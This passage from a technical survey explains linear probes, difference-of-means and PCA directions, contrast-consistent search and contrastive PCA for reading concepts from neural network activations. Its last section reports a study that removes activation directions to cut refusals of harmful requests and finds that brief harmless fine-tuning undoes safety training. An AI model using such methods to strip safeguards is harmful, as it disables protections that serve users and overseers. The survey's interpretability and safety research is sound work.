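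*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. Any separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, because the new point falls on one side of the separating hyperplane. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because we can tilt that hyperplane slightly in either direction. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d−1) labellings. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

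In the plane, a line through the origin can separate all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In general, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to d points and exactly half the labellings of 2d points. In high dimensions the change is abrupt. For d = 4,096 the halfway mark is 8,192 points. With 5% fewer points, all but about two in a million labellings are separable, and with 5% more, only about five in a million are. (A probe with an offset has one more free parameter, so d + 1 replaces d.)

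Mathematicians found this theorem several times. An earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), credits many authors with it and traces the proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Cover and Efron trace the two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826.

In the 1964 report, Cover also considers when the training points determine the label of a new one. He calls a new point ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. For random labels in high dimensions, nearly all new points are ambiguous until N reaches 2d, after which the ambiguous share is about d/(N − d). For example, 12,288 labelled points in 4,096 dimensions would leave half of all new points ambiguous. Probes usually do better because real labels are not random and activations of the same class tend to lie near each other.

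### Data piling and the widest margin

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many directions separate the classes. Along some of them, all the training examples in one class have exactly the same score, and all those in the other class share a different score. Statisticians call this data piling. It is possible because fixing the scores of N examples gives N linear equations in the probe's d weights, and these have a solution whenever the points are in general position and N is at most d.

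The maximal data piling direction puts the two piles as far apart as possible. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) gives its formula as T⁻δ, where δ is the estimated difference of means and T⁻ is the pseudo-inverse of the sample's total covariance. A pseudo-inverse inverts a matrix along the directions in which the data vary and maps the others to zero. When there are comfortably more examples than dimensions, this is Fisher's direction.

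Suppose two classes have the same distribution, a round cloud with unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, and we draw 100 training examples from each. Projecting onto the maximal piling direction sends each class's training examples to a single point, and the two points are about 8.8 standard deviations apart, but for new examples the average gap between the classes is zero.

A direction along which the training examples pile up can still be useful. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes directions along which new examples also pile up as the dimension grows. Under suitable assumptions, one of these directions classifies new examples perfectly in the limit.

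Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution on separable data, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always improves the fit. The weights keep growing, but their direction can settle. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains, citing a 2018 result by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, that gradient descent converges to the direction of maximum margin, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. A linear support vector machine looks for the same direction. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, can converge to a quite different direction, so the result depends partly on the choice of software. If every training example lies on the margin, which is common when dimensions far outnumber examples, the maximum-margin direction is also the maximal piling direction.

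### Noise in the difference of means

Having too few examples also affects a difference of means, even though it doesn't require fitting a boundary. Suppose again that d = 4,096 and both classes are round clouds with unit variance, but their means are now a distance of 3 apart. The true direction would separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.98.

As in the first section, n examples per class give noise with a squared length of about 2d/n, because each coordinate of the difference has error variance 2/n. For n = 100 that is 82, compared with 9 for the true difference. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the cosine between the estimate and the truth is about

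3 / √(9 + 2d/n).

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | AUROC on training examples | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With 100 examples per class, noise accounts for 90% of the estimate's squared length, yet the AUROC on new examples is 0.75. The score has variance 1 along any direction in a round cloud, so the error in direction only shrinks the gap between the classes, from 3 standard deviations to 0.94. That may be good enough for a rough detector. But it would be a mistake to compare this vector with other directions, or to add it to activations and attribute the result to the concept, because a different 100 examples per class would give a vector at nearly a right angle to it.

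The cosine between two independent estimates of a direction is about the square of each estimate's cosine with the true direction. Psychologists use the same relation for exams, where the correlation between two parallel tests is the square of each test's correlation with the true score. A researcher can therefore split the examples in half, compute a difference of means from each half, and take the square root of the cosine between the two differences to estimate each one's cosine with the true direction.

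The halves must not overlap. In the experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas in the previous section, any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions, so even differences of means that were pure noise would have had a cosine of about 0.75. The 0.99 they found is far above this and implies that noise made up only about 4% of the differences' squared length. The cosines between probe weights, 0.82 and 0.84, were much closer to 0.75, although that noise level is only a rough guide for weights.

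Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and most of the noise falls along the directions in which they vary most. In general, the squared length of the noise is 2/n times the sum of the within-class variances over all coordinates.

### When the covariance has no inverse

Fisher's direction also requires W⁻¹, but with 100 examples in each of two classes, the estimated variance is nonzero in at most 198 dimensions. It is zero in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,898, so inverting W would mean dividing by zero.

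Two obvious ways around this are to use the pseudo-inverse of W or that of T. The pseudo-inverse of W gives weights that lie entirely within the 198 dimensions. The pseudo-inverse of T gives the maximal piling direction, which has no within-class variance in the training sample and is therefore perpendicular to all of them. The two directions are thus perpendicular to each other, even though W⁻¹δ and T⁻¹δ point the same way when both inverses exist. In the example with a shift of length 3, the AUROC on new examples is about 0.56 with the pseudo-inverse of W and 0.74 with that of T.

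Bickel and Levina (2004) proved in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* that the worst-case error of Fisher's rule with the pseudo-inverse of W approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit. The result is for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and a standardised distance of at least c between the means. Their proof uses a round cloud, in which the few dimensions with estimated variance are random and contain only a tiny share of the difference between the means. In the example, that share is 198/4,096 of the squared length, or 4.8%, and the rule ignores the rest.

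They compared this with the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all covariances to zero. Its worst-case error approaches

1 − Φ(c√K / (1 + K)),

where K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For c = 3, the lowest achievable error is 6.7%, and the independence rule reaches it when K = 1. The bound rises to 13% for K = 5 and 30% for K = 30. Bickel and Levina estimated K at about 30 for a set of leukaemia data in which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's.

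Correlations can still be worth estimating, since the theorem covers only the worst case and one way of handling a missing inverse. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that Fisher's rule can have a much lower error than naive Bayes when the covariance is known and the variables are correlated. Even when examples outnumber dimensions, though, estimating W reduces the separation. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) gives a formula for the loss when the cloud is in fact round: the separation is multiplied by √(1 − y), where y is the ratio of dimensions to examples. With twice as many examples as dimensions, 71% of the separation is left.

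The independence rule can fail too. Bickel and Levina assumed that the later coordinates of the class means shrink quickly enough for the means to be estimated well. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that without such an assumption, noise in the estimated means alone can make almost any linear discriminant no better than guessing. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) shows that this can be avoided if the squared standardised distance between the classes, multiplied by √(n/d), is large enough. We can see why from the round cloud, where the gap on new examples is about ‖δ‖²√(n/2d) standard deviations when noise dominates. Here δ is the true difference, so adding dimensions without adding signal makes the probe worse.

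Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis, introduced in the previous section, adds λI to W so that it can be inverted. The component of δ along a direction with estimated variance s is then divided by s + λ, which is never zero. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives Fisher's direction as the limit for small λ and the difference of means as the limit for large λ. If W has no inverse, the limit for small λ is instead the maximal piling direction, because directions with no estimated variance get weight 1/λ, which far outweighs the rest. Friedman's method also has a second setting, which controls how much the covariance may differ between classes. Cross-validation chooses both this setting and λ.

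So the probes Sadeghi and Becker tested ranged from maximal piling to the difference of means. The best ones lay in between and separated the classes much better than the difference of means did. For those activations, estimating the correlations was well worthwhile even with fewer examples than dimensions, as long as the estimate was regularised.

### Whether sparse autoencoders help with scarce data

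Statisticians also deal with scarce data by using fewer coordinates. If most of the difference between two classes lies in a few coordinates, a probe that uses only those avoids the noise in the rest. We have little reason to expect the difference to lie in a few of the residual stream's own axes, but we would hope to find it in a few SAE features if each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

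In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

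Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods, including penalised logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and measures its AUROC on test data. Adding SAE probes to the options gave no meaningful average gain at any of 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, or when classes were imbalanced. With corrupted labels, validation data would be misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

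They also show how a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text did slightly better than ordinary probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens in this way, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. After they gave the ordinary probes a sensible way to combine tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

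The results apply to SAEs released up to 2024. Eight designs from that period showed a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend. The results also don't prove that SAE features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little. Penalised regression with a well-chosen penalty already handles scarce data, which leaves little room for improvement.

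### What each check rules out

Researchers can test whether a probe's score is meaningful in several ways. These tests measure different things, so a probe can pass one and fail another.

| Check | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | The probe only fits its training data | It reads something that goes along with the concept |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure scores this well on meaningless labels | The labels go along with some other property of the inputs |
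| Control task | The probe can easily learn arbitrary labels for words | The network holds the information but doesn't use it |
| Randomised network | The inputs and architecture are enough | Training improved the information, but the network doesn't use it |
| Correction for searching | The best of many layers was lucky | Any systematic error that affects all layers |

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in the activations of the image classifier ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, but they could have done so with any labels. The layer has far more than 100 dimensions, so by Cover's theorem a probe can separate 100 images in general position however they are labeled. On new images, the probes' average accuracy was 81%.

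To find out what the probes had learned, they collected 50 images without horses that the horse probe had flagged. They trained a second probe to detect these false alarms, and did the same for every other object. The second probes had never been trained on an image of their object, yet they detected the objects with 74% accuracy on average. The original probes must therefore rely heavily on features that also occur without the object. Some of these features may be body parts rather than background, since a cow that sets off the horse probe has some of the same parts as a horse.

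Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take the average cosine of 0.62 between the two probes as further evidence. This is less convincing because both probes used the same negative images. For differences of means, sharing the negatives produces a cosine of about 0.5 even if everything else is noise.

Changing the backgrounds gave stronger evidence. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues put the objects in front of random scenes, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the standard probes and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Probes they had trained to match the object's outline started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Some of the drop may be because the composite images look odd.

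They also measured robustness by how little the activation moved along the probe's direction after a flip, added noise or a new background. The standard probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1. But a random direction in 2,000 dimensions would score about 0.98, because it is nearly perpendicular to any change, so 0.94 is not a good score.

**Shuffled labels.** Retraining a probe many times on randomly permuted labels gives the null distribution of its score. On training data this is useless when dimensions outnumber examples, because probes trained on shuffled labels also score 100%. On new data it shows how high a probe can score by chance. With 50 test examples per class, the AUROC of a worthless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058, so about 4% of such probes score above 0.60. Every step that uses the labels, including any choice of features or layer, has to be repeated after each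 shuffle. If the examples come in pairs or share a question, the shuffling has to preserve that structure.

**Control tasks.** Even with plenty of data, a probe may learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

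A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags.

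Later papers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word can change its part of speech ("love" is a noun or a verb) but keeps the same label in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy there. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked through prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain the information the control task requires. A word's identity is usually easy to read from its activation, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

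*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well uses more bits, so memorising the labels increases the total.

**Randomised networks.** In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an early transformer, with all its weights set at random. The test used 300 film reviews and averaged the activations over the words of each review. Some principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on held-out reviews.

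The probe succeeds because the activations contain information about the label, not by chance. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average vector reflects which words the review contains, and words such as "terrible" help predict the label. But the network has not learned anything about sentiment.

To test that claim, the paper compares a trained network with B random versions of it and computes

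p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With B = 100 and 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third test used probes on the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places. Its random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

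A layer that fails this test may still have learned something. In the sentiment experiment, the trained network's advantage grew in later layers and might have been detectable with more reviews. The test also penalises a trained layer for preserving information that was already in the words.

The correlations in the random BERT, unlike the probe's success, are the kind of result that a standard correction for multiple tests should remove, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper deliberately left the correction out, as the original salmon analysis had. If a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers at the 5% level, about 30 of the 600 tests will succeed by chance. With 300 reviews, a correlation of 0.11 passes one such test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required correlation to about 0.23.

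The same problem arises when a researcher trains a probe on every layer and reports the best. Choosing the layer on separate validation data keeps the test score unbiased, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods this way. For the random-network test, a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers would require at least 239 random versions, because the smallest p-value possible with 100 is about 0.0099. But 100 versions are enough if the researcher compares the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one, because this is a single test that already accounts for choosing the best layer.

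## Principal components of contrast pairs, and contrastive PCA

Unlike probes and differences of means, PCA needs no labelled examples, so it is attractive for concepts that people cannot label reliably. But the direction of greatest variance can have nothing to do with the concept, as the cigar-shaped clouds in the first section show. To try to avoid this, some researchers apply PCA to the differences between paired prompts, and others subtract the variance of a second dataset.

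### Pairing prompts

Zou, Phan and colleagues popularized the paired approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). To find a direction for honesty, they gave a chat model the same statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest one. They subtracted one activation from the other, typically for 5 to 128 pairs, and took the first principal component of the differences. For concepts such as truthfulness, they asked the model how much of the concept a text contained and took the activation at the end of the question. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, this method reached 66–70% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 30% for the standard zero-shot test and 59% when they asked the model to rate each answer.

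Zou and colleagues used some labels, although they describe the procedure as unsupervised. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they needed labelled examples to decide which end meant "true". They also used a validation set to choose the layer.

Subtraction only helps if the two prompts in a pair have something in common. If we pair activations at random, each difference is between two independent draws from the same distribution. The differences then have covariance 2T, where T is the total covariance, so PCA on them finds the same directions as PCA on the activations themselves. For the cigars, the variances would be 18 along their length and 4 across, and the first principal component would still be the useless long axis. If each pair instead contains one member of each class, and shared content puts both at the same position along the cigar, the variation along the cigar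 cancels. The mean square of the difference across the cigars is 2² + 2 = 6, so the first principal component is now the concept direction.

This fits Zou and colleagues' observation that pairing worked better when the prompts were similar in everything but the concept. They also report that random pairs were often good enough. By the argument above, the pairing itself can't have contributed much with random pairs. A likelier explanation is that the prompt asked about the concept just before they recorded the activation, which would make the concept account for more of the variance. A small fraction of runs did much worse than average, which they attribute to superficial features that happened to dominate a small sample.

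### What centring removes

Let dᵢ be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it in pair i. The mean of these differences is δ, the difference of means, and we can call their covariance S. The average of dᵢdᵢᵀ, known as the uncentred second moment, is

M = S + δδᵀ.

Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of its inputs. If the inputs are the dᵢ, this removes δδᵀ and leaves S, which describes only how the pairs differ from one another. Subtracting the mean therefore discards the part of the difference that all pairs share, which is usually what the researcher wanted.

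For example, suppose the concept shifts activations by 3 along axis one, and the differences have variance 1 on axis one and 4 on axis two. Centred PCA returns axis two because its variance is larger, even though that axis is perpendicular to the difference of means. Uncentred PCA adds the squared mean to each variance, so it compares 1 + 3² = 10 with 4 and returns axis one. If the differences are Gaussian, the activation with the concept scores higher than its partner in 99.9% of pairs on axis one and 50% on axis two.

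Uncentred PCA also fails if the variance on axis two exceeds 10. Its first component can tilt even when the variance is lower. For example, it lies 13 degrees from axis one if the two coordinates of the differences have a covariance of 1.5. Given enough pairs, the difference of means stays on axis one in both cases.

Randomly swapping the order within pairs keeps centring from removing δ. Each difference becomes +dᵢ or −dᵢ, which leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged but brings the average difference close to zero, so centring removes little. If a share p of the pairs has the concept first, centring keeps 4p(1 − p) of δδᵀ. This is the p(1 − p) rule from the first section, applied to two classes of differences whose means are 2δ apart. In the example, centred PCA returns axis one when p is between about 9% and 91%.

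Random swapping can fail when there are very few pairs. With five pairs, the random signs are all the same one time in 16, and centring then removes all of δδᵀ. Alternating the signs is safer, and with five pairs it keeps 96% of δδᵀ.

The mistake is easy to miss because centred PCA sometimes works. Suppose half of the pairs shift by 6 along axis one and the other half don't shift at all. The mean shift is still 3, but the variance on axis one is now 1 + 9 = 10, so centred PCA returns axis one. It succeeds when the concept is much stronger in some pairs than in others, but fails when every pair shows the concept equally, and a careful researcher would try to make pairs of this second kind.

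### Definitions in current tools and papers

Zou and colleagues avoided the problem by alternating the signs of the differences for processes such as lying, and by using random pairs, whose order is already arbitrary, for concepts. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), gives the formula as PCA on the differences, without alternating signs. Anyone who applies that formula to consistently ordered pairs with standard software will lose the difference of means, because the software subtracts the mean before computing the components.

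Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) offer two versions of PCA on contrast pairs in EasySteer, a toolkit for steering language models. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both its members. This turns each pair into dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which average to zero, so the second moment is M/4 and the components are the same as those from uncentred PCA on the differences. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences, and its definition leaves open whether they are centred. Both versions then flip the component if the positive examples score lower on average. This corrects the sign but can't fix a component that lies along the wrong axis.

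Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. They define their PCA method as the first component of the mean-centred differences. This version discards δ unless a step outside the definition varies the order within the pairs.

| Version | Input to PCA | Does it keep the difference of means? |
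|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, concepts | Differences within random pairs, scaled to equal length | Yes, because the order is random |
| Zou and colleagues, processes | Differences with alternating signs | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, "Center PCA" | Both members of each pair, minus their midpoint | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, "Diff PCA" | Positive minus negative activation | Only if PCA does not centre |
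| Ribeiro and colleagues | Differences minus their mean | No, if the pairs all have the same order |

Ribeiro and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two programming benchmarks, varying the prompt, the token position and the method. Only the choice of method had the same better option on both benchmarks, with the difference of means generally beating PCA. They attribute this to PCA losing the concept when something else, such as program length, varies more between pairs. Centring would be a second reason. PCA still scored 81.4% on held-out pairs from BigCodeBench, against 83.3% for the difference of means, when the directions were fitted to pairs of a correct program and a copy with one inserted bug. On HumanEval the scores were 65.1% and 71.6%. If PCA did discard δ, the effect of a bug on the activations must have varied a lot between programs.

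Xu and colleagues got mixed results when they compared PCA with the difference of means for steering models towards truthful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the difference of means raised it to 56.8%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference of means did slightly better, with 60.1% against 59.2% for PCA. They don't specify which version of PCA they used.

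In theory, PCA adds little when researchers know which member of each pair has the concept. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the first component of uncentred data is in practice almost parallel to the data's mean. For contrast pairs, the mean difference is δ, which takes one subtraction to compute. PCA is more useful when the order within each pair is unknown, because the average difference is then not meaningful.

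### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues faced that situation in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, using a probe trained without true/false labels. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote two prompts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", so that one of them gave the correct answer, and recorded the activation for each.

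In this case centring is right. The difference between the "yes" and "no" activations for question i is roughly

dᵢ = a + sᵢδ + noise,

where a is the effect of the word "yes" as opposed to "no", and sᵢ is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 otherwise. Burns and colleagues normalised the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately, which removes a. If the correct answers are evenly split between yes and no, all of δδᵀ remains.

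Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then trains a linear probe followed by a logistic function. The probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "yes" and "no" versions are true, and training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the CCS loss is zero when the probabilities the probe assigns to a statement and its opposite add up to one. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

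Burns and colleagues also tried the first principal component of the normalised differences. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that this reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, so most of the success came from the contrast pairs rather than the logical consistency that CCS is named after. Zou and colleagues later compared their PCA method with CCS on six tasks, using a DeBERTa model. Their method averaged 82% accuracy, and CCS averaged 69%. They took the CCS figures from the earlier paper and used different prompts for their method, so the prompts may account for part of the gap.

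In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS objective does not single out truth. Suppose h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the loss is zero, its lowest possible value, because the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller of them is zero.

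A linear probe can't express every rule, but if there are more dimensions than activations, it can fit almost any labelling of the training questions, for the reasons given in the previous section. The separate centring excludes only the all-yes and all-no labellings. With more data, the probe can no longer fit arbitrary labels, but it can still fit any feature that the activations represent in the right form, and the loss doesn't favour truth over other such features.

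Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They randomly added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", to prompts about film reviews. CCS and PCA then often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment. In another experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and both methods often sorted the prompts by her opinion.

It may seem odd that the added word affects the differences at all, since both prompts in a pair contain it. It does so if the word changes how the model represents "yes" relative to "no". We then have

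dᵢ = a + sᵢδ + tᵢη + noise,

where tᵢ is +1 for one word and −1 for the other, and η is the size and direction of that change. If the words are balanced and unrelated to the correct answers, the covariance of the differences contains both δδᵀ and ηηᵀ. When δ and η are perpendicular and the noise is equal in all directions, PCA picks whichever is longer.

In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed a partial fix called cluster normalisation. It clusters the pairs, then normalises the activations separately within each cluster. If the clusters match the two words, this subtracts a + η from one group and a − η from the other, leaving only truth. The method works for distractors that form visible clusters, but it would also remove truth if the clusters matched the correct answers. Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from its simulation of somebody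 else's.

### Contrastive PCA

Pairs cancel unwanted variation one example at a time. Contrastive PCA does this for whole datasets, so it doesn't need matched examples. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, start with a target dataset that contains the structure of interest and a background dataset that contains only the unwanted variation. After centring both and computing their covariances C_X and C_Y, they look for the unit vector v that maximises

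vᵀC_Xv − α vᵀC_Yv.

Contrastive PCA finds the top eigenvector of C_X − αC_Y, where C_X is the covariance of the target data and C_Y that of the background. With α = 0, this is ordinary PCA on the target. As α goes to infinity, it becomes PCA on the target restricted to directions in which the background doesn't vary. Abid and colleagues prove that the values of α in between give every efficient compromise, meaning every direction whose target variance can't be raised without raising background variance, and whose background variance can't be lowered without lowering target variance.

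In their main illustration, the target was 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones superimposed on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly found variation in the grass. With other photographs of grass as the background and α = 2, the zeros and ones formed two clusters under contrastive PCA. Photographs of bikes or the sky worked about as well as grass, so the background doesn't have to match the unwanted variation exactly.

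The method gives no single correct α. Abid and colleagues try 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000, group those that give similar results, and show the user one plot from each of a few groups. *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (2020) selects a single value automatically.

We can also avoid α by maximising a ratio instead of a difference:

vᵀC_Xv / vᵀC_Yv.

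The solution satisfies the generalised eigenvalue problem C_Xv = ρC_Yv, and the largest ρ is the best ratio. We can get the same solution by whitening the data with the background covariance, running PCA on the whitened target data, and converting the weights back. Maximising the ratio is also a special case of maximising the difference. When α equals the largest ρ, no direction gives a positive difference and the direction with the best ratio gives exactly zero, so that direction is the top eigenvector of C_X − αC_Y.

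Now suppose that the target is an unlabelled mixture of two classes, and the background is a sample from one of them. If both classes have the same within-class covariance W, then C_X = T = W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ and C_Y = W. The ratio becomes

1 + p(1 − p)(vᵀδ)² / (vᵀWv),

which is Fisher's criterion apart from constants. The best direction is therefore W⁻¹δ, Fisher's discriminant, even though nobody has labelled the mixture. For the cigars, the ratio is 9/9 = 1 along their length and 2/1 = 2 across, so the method finds the concept that ordinary PCA missed. The version with α finds it too, for any α above 7/8.

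In general the choice of α matters more than this. At α = 1, subtracting W from T leaves only p(1 − p)δδᵀ, and the top eigenvector is the difference of means. For larger α, the eigenvector equation gives

v ∝ (W + cI)⁻¹δ,

with c falling from infinity at α = 1 to zero at α = ρ, where v is Fisher's direction. These are the same directions, between the difference of means and Fisher's, that Sadeghi and Becker compared for probing and steering. In the two-dimensional example from the section on Fisher, ρ is about 1.69. Above ρ, c is negative and the method goes past Fisher's direction towards the direction in which the background varies least.

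Centring can also cause problems here. *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) shows that the first contrastive component changes when the target is the entire dataset instead of one cluster. Centring a single-cluster target removes the cluster's mean, so the distance between clusters no longer contributes to the target's variance.

### Comparing aligned and base models

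Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, used contrastive PCA to look for what safety training adds to a language model. The target was the activations of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and the background was the activations of its base version, from before that training. Both models processed the same 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues chose the penalty, α = 100, from eight values by how well a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts, so this use of the method relied on labels.

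On held-out prompts, the first contrastive component separated the means of the two kinds of prompt by 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations in the four main models. To test whether the models use this direction to refuse, Lee and colleagues removed it from the activations at one layer while six models responded to 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they repeated the test with three other directions: the first ordinary principal component, the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, and a random direction. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused. Asterisks mark refusal rates whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below that of the unmodified model.

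| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary PCA | Contrastive PCA | Difference of means | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 2* | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 84 | 86 | 68* | 86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31 | 8* | 9* | 13* | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 17 | 11 | 6* | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 96 |

Contrastive PCA clearly reduced refusals in one model, ordinary PCA in two and the difference of means in three. The criterion for a clear reduction is strict, because the fall from 22% to 11% in SOLAR would also count under a standard test of two proportions, with p of about 0.03 before correction for multiple tests. Three of the models initially refused less than a quarter of the requests, so there was little refusal to remove. But contrastive PCA did not change the refusal rate in Qwen and Gemma, which refused most often.

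The choice of background may partly explain this. A background should lack the structure of interest, but a base model may well distinguish harmful from harmless text before any safety training. Contrastive PCA would then penalise the direction that refusal depends on. A penalty of 100 is severe, and it also pushes the result towards directions in which the base model's activations don't vary in the sample. With 1,000 prompts and d = 4,096, there are at least 3,097 such dimensions. In the four main models, the average cosine between the first contrastive component and the difference of means was only 0.10 to 0.33. The first five contrastive components together did better, coming within 20 degrees of the difference of means in five of eight models.

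Lee and colleagues also combined the separation at each layer, its depth and its angle to the difference of means into a score intended to predict how easily harmless fine-tuning would undo a model's safety training. Of five initially safe models, Gemma had the lowest score and was the only one that did not comply with every harmful request after fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. It complied with 68% of them. This is weak evidence for the score, because a random score would rank Gemma lowest one time in five. Gemma also complied with every request after fine-tuning on 10 to 150 examples.

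### A signal in the low-variance directions

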